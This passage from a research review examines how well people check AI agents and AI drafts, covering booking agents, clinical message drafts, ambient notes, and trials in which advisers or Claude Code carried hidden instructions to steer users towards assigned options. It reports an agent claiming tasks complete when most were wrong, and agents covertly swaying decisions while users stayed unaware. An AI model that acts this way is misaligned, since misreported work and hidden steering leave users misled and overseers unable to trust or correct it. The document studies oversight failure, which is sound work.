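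*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines how well people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always checked its action, but many looked only at the item the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of product, then went back to the website and decided the product might be too small.

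People supervising the agent, together with the agent itself, avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The agent was responsible for some of this. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five are a better test of the supervisor. Supervisors did better than people working alone on four of them. For example, they avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of cases, compared with 33% for people working alone. On the fifth, they did worse, avoiding an unnecessary account registration in 25% of cases, compared with 40%. Each percentage comes from about 11 people.

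Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, collected rare evidence from people's own tasks. Four blind or low-vision people used an agent for a week on shopping, travel, calendar and other sites. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 (39%) were correct. Of the rest:

- In 113, the agent made a plain mistake, such as adding the "cheapest" item without sorting by price.
- In 107, the request left out details such as a travel date, and the agent left fields empty or kept the default values.
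- In 75, several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one without asking.

Interviews about some of these tasks showed that participants had not known about other valid options in 95% of the ambiguous cases. One had asked for the cheapest sparkling water and got one of several at the same price, without learning that others had different flavours or better ratings. The interviews covered only six tasks per person, so the percentage is imprecise. Sighted users could more easily notice alternatives on the page, but the Operator study suggests that they often don't look.

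The agent's choices may also be skewed. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites several studies that found systematic biases in what AI agents buy. Someone who sees only the chosen product can't detect such a pattern.

### Little evidence from real bookings

Even Peng and colleagues' field study provides little evidence about completed purchases, because the researchers instructed the agent not to check out orders on its own. None of these experiments followed people who paid for a flight or hotel through an agent and later found out whether it was the right one.

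Newer work mostly doesn't measure whether users notice an agent's mistakes. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests when a shopping agent should buy outright and when it should ask, which concerns the agent's judgement rather than the shopper's. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 people read descriptions of failed tasks and rated how serious the failures were, but the study didn't test whether they would notice such a failure themselves. In a trial of the calendar assistant *ScheduleMe* (2025), 20 people reported completing 92% of their tasks, but an appointment at the wrong time would have counted as a success if nobody noticed it.

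More capable agents can still give users outdated information. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which information changes while the agent works. Claude Opus 5 failed all ten runs when a change came without notice, but passed all ten when the final review step displayed the current record again. If an agent's summary relied on the old information, a user who compared the summary with the original request might find nothing wrong.

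Field research may also become harder if sellers turn agents away. Campbell (2026) reports in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that the airline considers such bookings a security risk and thinks they may break federal transport and aviation rules.

### What carries over from coding

Programmers who missed silent defects were almost as confident as those who fixed them. The pattern was similar with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface, where people who missed an error were, if anything, more confident than those who caught one (4.82 against 4.23 out of 7). People in both settings also relied on the agent itself for evidence that its work was correct, either by asking it to test its code or by believing its log.

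The detection rates themselves do not carry over to booking agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, they varied widely between short Python tasks, which the researchers had not seen in their pilot tests. Rates that vary this much within one kind of work can't predict how many wrong bookings people will catch. Anthropic's detection rate for dangerous commands is also a poor guide, because it came from sessions with many permission prompts. An agent that books one flight may ask for approval only once, so the user has little chance to become habituated, and the user is about to spend their own money.

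A traveller who wants to know whether the agent overlooked a better hotel has to redo the search, whereas a programmer can run a test. Under the inspection model, it is reasonable to spend five seconds checking the date and skip a 20-minute search. Expertise may also help less than it does in programming, because travellers who know what they like may still not know which hotels were available.

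## AI-drafted messages: field records and simulations

Clinicians who answer patients' messages can spot an AI's mistakes more easily than travellers who book through an AI agent. They know the subject, can open the patient's record, and see the whole draft before the patient receives anything. Some hospitals also keep both the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent, so researchers can compare the two. This makes replies to patients the best-documented case of people reviewing AI-written messages. This is a suggestion interface because the clinician has to press Send.

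### Stanford's five-week pilot

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the earliest trials in working clinics. For five weeks in July and August 2023, 162 clinicians at Stanford received draft replies from GPT-4, an OpenAI model several generations behind current ones. GPT-4 wrote each draft from the patient's message, a few details such as age and allergies, and the note from the last visit. Clinicians could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

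On average, clinicians started with the draft in 20% of the replies for which they had one. This average counts each clinician equally, whether they answered five messages or 300. Across all replies with drafts, the figure is about 14%, since the average clinician used 8.6 drafts out of 59.4. Pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while the doctors and advanced practitioners they worked with used 15%.

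Replies took about 260 seconds on average before the pilot and about 12 seconds longer during it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The pilot could also have missed a real time saving, because clinicians started from a draft in only about 11% of their replies. Even if each of those drafts had saved a full minute, the average reply would have been less than seven seconds shorter.

Clinicians found the work less tiring. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average score for mental load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. The pilot had no control group, and enthusiasm for a new tool may have contributed to the drop. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less demanding than writing even when it takes as long. One clinician, however, complained of having to check whether the draft was appropriate before starting on the patient's request.

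### What "used" and "edited" mean

In the Stanford logs, a draft counts as used once a clinician clicks "start with draft", before any editing. That would include a clinician who then deleted every word, but not one who read the draft, borrowed its main point and typed a fresh reply. The usage rate therefore doesn't measure how often clinicians reviewed or approved drafts, and Garcia and colleagues did not measure how much of each draft clinicians kept.

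Few studies have measured editing in working clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, seven of them in live hospital systems. Only one of those seven, by Afshar and colleagues, calculated an edit distance, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour to turn the draft into the final reply.

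Edit distance measures how much the text changed, but not how much the change mattered. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg has a distance of one, while deleting a friendly closing sentence might have a distance of 60. By this measure, a clinician who trims every draft and never checks a dose would look more thorough than one who reads closely and makes a single correction.

Afshar and colleagues found that physicians used 17.5% of drafts. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, 2.6% of drafts were "used without or with minimal provider edits". Physicians therefore made more than minimal edits to most of the drafts they used, about 85% if the 2.6% is a share of all drafts and about 97% if it is a share of used drafts.

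### Adoption and time in later pilots

The pilots that reported usage rates mostly agree that clinicians leave the majority of drafts alone:

| Pilot | Participants | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 | 20% |
| Afshar and colleagues, first phases | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | 44, including 17 nurses | 35.8% |
| English and colleagues | 119 | 12% |
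| New York health system | 75 | 19.4% |

The follow-up by Afshar and colleagues stands out, but it added nurses, who may find drafts more useful than physicians do. The first four rows also come from hospitals that used the same records software and GPT-4, so the table is better evidence about one early product than about AI drafting in general.

Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that drafts save time. In one pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply, and sent longer replies. In examples from that pilot, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports low adoption, a "near-universal need for clinician edits" and inconsistent time savings. It shares authors and many studies with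 the earlier review, so its confirmation is only partly independent.

The New York figures come from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analysed ten months of logs. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. According to NYU Stern, the median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one.

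That 24-second saving may not be real, because clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the simpler messages. Skimming unused drafts could also easily cancel it out. A clinician who uses one draft in five saves 24 seconds on that reply but loses them if skimming each of the other four takes six seconds. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got an answer.

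### Planted errors in drafts to patients

For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 AI drafts written for real Stanford patients and found at least one error in 57, with faulty clinical reasoning in 54. The error rate among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many that an automated checker had flagged. The physician assessed the drafts as they were before any clinician edited them. Stanford's archive also contains the final replies, so researchers could use it to measure how often clinicians remove such errors.

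Biro and colleagues measured error detection directly in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians answered patient messages using AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors, including false statements and potentially harmful omissions.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with each error. At most five can therefore have dealt adequately with every error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

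These figures also show that an edit is weak evidence of review. If seven to nine physicians sent a given draft untouched and 13 to 15 missed its error, then four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. Most participants were satisfied with the tool, three-quarters considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload.

The sample was small, and the patients were simulated. A physician who has treated someone for years may notice at once that a draft mentions the wrong drug, which would raise the detection rate in a clinic, but a full inbox at the end of the day could lower it.

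### Discarding most drafts, trusting the rest

The field studies and the simulation measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The pilots measured how many of all drafts clinicians started from. Clinicians rejected most drafts and usually rewrote the others. In the simulation, Biro and colleagues tracked only drafts that contained an error, and physicians sent many of these unchanged. A clinician could discard four drafts out of five and still review the fifth poorly.

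Discarding a draft protects against any errors in it, and clinicians seem to discard the worse drafts. In a small study that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians' decisions to use drafts correlated strongly with automated measures of the drafts' quality. But a clear, complete draft can score well on such measures even if it contains a wrong dose.

Low adoption may therefore be limiting the harm. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, 10% of them contain a serious error, and clinicians start from 200 of them. If they choose without regard to errors, 20 of those 200 will contain one, and at the simulation's detection rate about 13 of the 20 will reach patients uncorrected. If clinicians come to use 800 drafts and review them no better, the number rises to about 53. The error rate in the drafts would have to fall to 2.5% to bring the number back to 13.

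An experiment with eye surgeons shows how a clinician can disagree with a draft and still leave it unchanged. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by giving the AI instructions. When they edited directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts (24%).

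They probably read the drafts they left alone. The published averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each, which is enough to read a draft of around 60 words. But they needed a strong reason to change one. One surgeon said, "I edited only where there was strong disagreement." This surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the AI's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

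Across both kinds of editing, surgeons most often deleted unneeded detail (63 times). They also added missing or local information 43 times, corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times, and reworded or reorganised answers nine times. Some of the corrections were important. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a surgeon corrected it to say that some steps do use needles. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when two would have been enough.

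The lightly edited answers were no worse than those written from scratch. Other surgeons at the hospital, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch were also much shorter and left more out. For routine questions like these, a surgeon who changes little in a draft may give patients better information than they would without one.

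*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) gives another view of how much of a draft clinicians accept. It compared AI drafts with replies that paid clinicians wrote to 300 real patient messages without seeing a draft. With minimal instructions, three small models produced drafts in which only 7% of the content matched the clinician's reply on average, and which covered 26% of what the clinician had written. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

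By that standard, a clinician who wanted to send their usual reply would have to replace nearly the whole draft. The eye surgeons, who had a more capable model and simpler questions, left three-quarters of their drafts unchanged. Part of the gap is harmless, since two replies can differ in almost every sentence and both be good. But people who start from a draft seem to check whether it is acceptable instead of working out what the patient needs to know, so they may never think of a question they would have asked if they had written the reply themselves.

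A wrong dose mostly harms the patient, but clinicians have professional and legal reasons to care about it that many other users of AI drafts lack.

### Notes written from recorded consultations

Many clinicians now use software that records and transcribes consultations and drafts the medical notes. The clinician is supposed to review each note before it enters the patient's record. Errors in the record can last longer than errors in a message, because other clinicians may rely on the note years later.

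Clinicians do change facts in these notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 713 edits by content, and an edit could fall into several categories:

- 40.0% concerned procedures, tests or laboratory orders.
- 30.3% concerned symptoms.
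- 27.3% concerned medication, such as replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose in milligrams.
- 25.9% concerned diagnoses.
- 7.2% concerned style, such as how certain or how polite the note sounded.

The eye surgeons mostly shortened their drafts, while these clinicians mostly edited clinical details, probably because a note has to support later treatment and billing, and its readers are professionals. However, the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages describe the kinds of edits clinicians make. They don't measure how many notes clinicians sign unchanged or how many errors they miss.

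Thirty clinicians at the same institution explained their edits in interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. They wanted to make the notes more accurate, reduce their legal risk and meet billing rules. They described drafts that attributed a statement to the wrong speaker, made confident claims without evidence or left out important details.

Missing details are particularly hard to catch. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, explains that a reviewer who wants to find an omission has to recognise what is absent, while a false statement is on the page. A clinician can check for false statements by asking whether each line of the note is true. To find an omission, they have to remember the consultation well enough to notice that, for instance, the patient's remark about chest pain is missing. A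 clinician who leaves the note until the evening may have seen a dozen other patients in between. Reading the note more slowly would not help much, because nothing in it points to the gap.

Omissions are also more common than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contain invented information, and that the notes leave out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Evaluators classed 44% of inventions and 16.7% of omissions as serious, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. But a transcript has more sentences than a note. For a consultation with 100 sentences and a note with 30, these rates imply about 0.6 serious omissions and 0.2 serious inventions. A reviewer who caught every invention in the note but none of the omissions would therefore miss about three-quarters of the serious errors.

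Clinicians also leave things out when they write their own notes, and in direct comparisons they did so more often than AI did. An AI draft can therefore be more complete than the note it replaces and still have gaps that its reviewer won't find.

Human review can work well when the errors are visible. In notes produced by speech recognition, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to O'Kane and colleagues. Speech recognition errors often look wrong to a specialist. In one test of dental software, an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day became one to wear it for at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that, but might not notice if the whole instruction were missing. In simulations, clinicians also needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which uses up much of the time they might save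 by not writing it.

### Ordinary email and chat

Researchers know far less about how people review AI drafts in ordinary email and chat. A hospital can compare a draft with the reply sent because one system stores both. When someone pastes a chatbot's draft into a mail program, one company has the draft and another has the sent message. A company that offers drafting inside its own mail program could measure how much users change the drafts, but outside researchers would need its cooperation and access to private correspondence.

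The clinical results are a poor substitute for such data. People writing about their own plans know the facts better than a clinician knows a patient's history, so they should recognise a wrong meeting time if they read it. But they have less reason to read it, since most emails carry little risk and no professional body will ask about them. It is unclear which effect is stronger, or whether people mostly correct facts or adjust the tone. Fluent writing may lower scrutiny further by making a draft look finished.

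Anthropic's January 2026 study of disempowerment patterns examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later regretted it. Some of these users felt that the message had not really come from them.

These cases differ from the planted errors in the simulation. The user may have read every word, and the message may have contained no false statement. The mistake was sending it, or letting an AI speak for them at all. Checking the draft for errors would not have prevented that, although waiting a day might have. The conversations can't show how common such regret is, because Anthropic learns of it only when a user returns to the chat and mentions it. Many users probably never report back, whether they regret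 a message or are pleased with it.

### When nobody sees a draft

All the clinical studies measured the stage at which users can discard a draft, and an agent that sends messages on its own removes that stage. Some products, such as Gemini Spark, still ask for confirmation before sending.

In the New York records, clinicians answered about 200 out of 1,000 incoming messages. If they started from a draft in 19.4% of those replies, they used about 39 of the 1,000 drafts. An agent that sent every draft would have sent about 960 messages that clinicians chose not to use as a starting point. Many might have been harmless, such as a polite answer to a patient who had only written to say thanks. But clinicians decided not to answer, or to telephone instead, without editing anything, and an agent would have had to make those decisions for them.

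No comparable field study has measured how often agents send wrong or unwanted messages without showing a draft, or how often users later read what was sent. Users have reported agents altering mailboxes without permission, but complaints don't provide a rate. To calculate one, a company would have to take a random sample of messages its agent had sent, ask the users to judge them, and record which ones the users had already opened. It would also have to ask some recipients, because users, like clinicians, may not notice what a message left out.

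## How polished output and persuasive agents affect scrutiny

The eye surgeons left most AI drafts unchanged, and people checking browser agents accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable. Polished writing may have discouraged them from checking. They may also have trusted the AI, found its argument persuasive or wanted to avoid the effort. Experiments can partly separate these causes by changing one at a time.

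### Two kinds of fluency

Fluency can mean that something is easy to read because it uses familiar words and a clear order. It can also mean that something looks finished, like a report with headings and charts or an app whose buttons respond. A tax form looks finished but is hard to read, while a chat reply can be easy to read but look like a first attempt. Neither kind is the same as accuracy, since a message with the wrong appointment time can read as smoothly as one with the right time.

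When people did the work themselves, polish was some evidence of quality, since someone who spent an hour on a report's layout had probably also read it. Suppose 80% of an office's reports are right, and the right ones are twice as likely as the wrong ones to be polished. The odds that a report is right are 4 to 1, or 8 to 1 if it is polished, so about 11% of polished reports are wrong, compared with 20% of all reports. If an AI also gets 80% of its reports right but polishes every one, 20% of its polished reports are wrong.

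A reader who judges the AI's reports by the old standard will estimate the chance of an error at 11% when it is 20%. In the inspection model, this makes a check seem worth little more than half its true value, so the reader may skip checks that are worth doing.

### Fewer questions about finished work

To look for this pattern in ordinary use, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index*, where "fluency" means a person's skill in working with AI. Each conversation had several exchanges between a user and Claude. An automated tool recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artefact, meaning a finished item such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

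| User's behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artefact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Provided examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 points |

When users wanted an artefact, they gave more direction but questioned the result less. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points. How much the gaps matter depends on how common each behaviour is. If users checked facts in 10% of plain conversations, a drop of 3.7 points would remove more than a third of the checks. If they checked facts in 40%, the same drop would remove less than a tenth.

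These are correlations, because users chose what to ask for. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a medicine. Users may also have checked artefacts in ways Anthropic couldn't see, such as reading them closely, running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

Low engagement does not seem to explain the pattern. Users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to notice missing context. Conversations with artefacts involved more refinement, which should have led to more questioning. Comparing equally long and active conversations might therefore show a larger gap, but it wouldn't establish that the finished look caused the gap.

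### Changing the wording and keeping the answer

Experimenters can test the effect of presentation by giving people the same answer in different words. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They varied how long the accompanying explanation was and how sure it sounded.

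People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People also tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal estimate of its confidence, people were better at judging the answers' accuracy.

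Longer explanations take more effort to read, so ease of reading can't easily account for the effect of length. The effect is closer to that of a finished appearance, since a long explanation looks thorough. People were also estimating how likely an answer was to be right, and someone who puts that chance at 75% may still decide to check the answer.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's responses expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in them and agreed with them less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

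People respond to how certain an answer sounds, and they can respond quite differently to two phrases that express the same doubt. Paying attention to a warning of uncertainty is partly sensible, because the warning is information about the answer as well as a matter of style. But the warning protects people only if the model expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

### Following a chatbot into wrong answers

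In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

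Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong.

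Shaw and Nave report a Cohen's *h* of 0.81 for the contrast between right and wrong chatbot answers. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two proportions, and 0.8 is large by a common rule of thumb. The effect of consulting the chatbot was probably larger, because the averages include questions on which participants didn't consult it. If they consulted it on 55% of questions and were unaffected on the rest, a 15-point fall overall would mean a 27-point fall on the questions where they did.

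Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from strategically handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. But the scores alone can't show which one occurred. A participant who reasoned that chatbots usually solve such puzzles and deliberately accepted the answer would score the same as one who accepted it without thinking.

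The effort of checking probably doesn't explain the whole effect. An answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes a few seconds to check, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and got feedback on each question, which gave them more reason to check. These changes may have weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

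People tended to follow the AI more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. Trust is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but Shaw and Nave did not vary it experimentally. They also did not vary how polished the chatbot's answers were, so the experiments can't show whether fewer people would have followed a wrong answer that was less polished.

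### Advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also steer people towards a worse choice by arguing for it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Each decision had one option that best suited the situation and three worse ones. The adviser might steer someone choosing a fitness tracker towards one with a hard-to-cancel subscription, or tell someone who had fallen out with a friend to blame themselves.

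One AI adviser was neutral, a second had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of known influence tactics. The odds that people would prefer the inferior option were roughly five to eight times as high with the second and third advisers as with the neutral one. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

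Most people still found these advisers helpful. For emotional decisions, 87.2% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.5% and 75.6% for the two with a hidden aim. For financial decisions, the figures were 97.5%, 86.8% and 78.9%, in the same order. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect such steering could easily miss it.

The advisers had different goals, so the shift in preferences is better evidence of persuasion than of polish. The researchers had designed one option to be the best, so they could also count a move away from it as a mistake, but in many professional decisions no option is known to be best.

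### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter". In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a trial with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what effect something had. The analysts worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service improved productivity and recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

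The task involved five decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
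| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

These choices can change the conclusion. If advice raised yields by 6% and costs by 5%, the gain per hectare would clear the board's threshold, but the gain per unit of cost would be only about 1%.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

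On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If no analyst deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, about 72 of every 100 decisions depended on which option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

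| What the agent's preference affected | Effect | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that the agent changed the recommendation by arguing for one. But the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate on which the recommendation depended. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is imprecise because the preferences were assigned by four coin flips, which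 have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each.

KIberblick found that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion to give up. But when the agent disagreed with a position the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

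### What the analysts said afterwards

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

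The analysts may have been aware of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason without saying who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, someone reading the analysts' justifications would rarely learn that the agent had proposed the choice.

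People also misjudge what influences them outside AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

### Why a defensible choice can still be a problem

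None of the four analytical choices was an error, so the 86% can't be used to work out how often analysts catch errors. An analyst who sees little difference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The analysts who used the agent also did better technical work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

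A second opinion can be worth less when both people use agents with the same preferences. Organisations ask for second opinions because two people who reach the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than one. Suppose two analysts each make the same four decisions, and working alone would be equally likely to choose either of two options each time. They would agree on any one decision half the time, and on all four about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision about 76% of the time, and on all four about 33% of the time. Much of their agreement would come from the agent, but it would look like independent confirmation.

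Agents have consistent preferences even when nobody assigns them. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. 凤凰网 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that if many teams used the same model, its preferences could create a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would not notice these preferences, because every choice is defensible.

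Human analysts can be biased too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares coding agents with social scientists who studied the effects of immigration. The scientists' estimates leaned towards their own attitudes. Telling two agents to hold an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Relying on an agent might therefore reduce the effect of an analyst's politics while making different analysts' work more alike. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, the agent had instructions to favour particular options, and most analysts adopted those options. Anyone who can write an agent's hidden instructions may be able to influence an analysis in the same way.

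### How far the trial's result extends

Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data.

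Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Lasser suspects that people are easier to sway when a task matters less to them and the agent's preference doesn't clash with their own. An economist with firm views on farm subsidies might have resisted more. However, Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate this result, though it had more reason to exaggerate its comparisons of auto mode with manual approval.

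Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 people the trial could have missed moderate differences. Expertise seems to matter more when some answers are wrong, since it can help people recognise an invalid solution but may not give them a reason to reject a sound one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

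### Polish, persuasion, trust and cost

The best evidence that presentation affects scrutiny comes from studies of wording. Longer explanations make people more confident in the same answer, and people are less likely to follow an answer that expresses doubt in the first person. The evidence that people check output less when it looks finished is weaker, because it comes mainly from the AI Fluency Index, where the tasks differed as well as how finished the output looked.

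In theory, the two kinds of fluency could have opposite effects on checking. Text that is easy to read takes less time to check, which should encourage people to do it, but a finished appearance makes errors seem less likely, which should discourage them. A neat table has both features, and it might also make a missing row easier to spot. To measure these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to review the same flawed budget as either plain notes or a formatted spreadsheet, then count how many in each group find the error.

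Persuasion explains the results of the experiment with hidden aims better than polish does, because people's preferences depended on which option the adviser promoted. In the analysts' trial, a coin flip set the agent's preference, so we know that the preference changed the outcome, but not why. The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, trusted its competence or accepted the first workable proposal to save time. A further trial could have the agent use its preferred method without arguing for it. If analysts adopted that method just as often, persuasion would not be needed to explain the result. If they then chose the other method more often when switching took only one click, saving effort would be part of the reason.

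## What users report: interviews, surveys and documented failures

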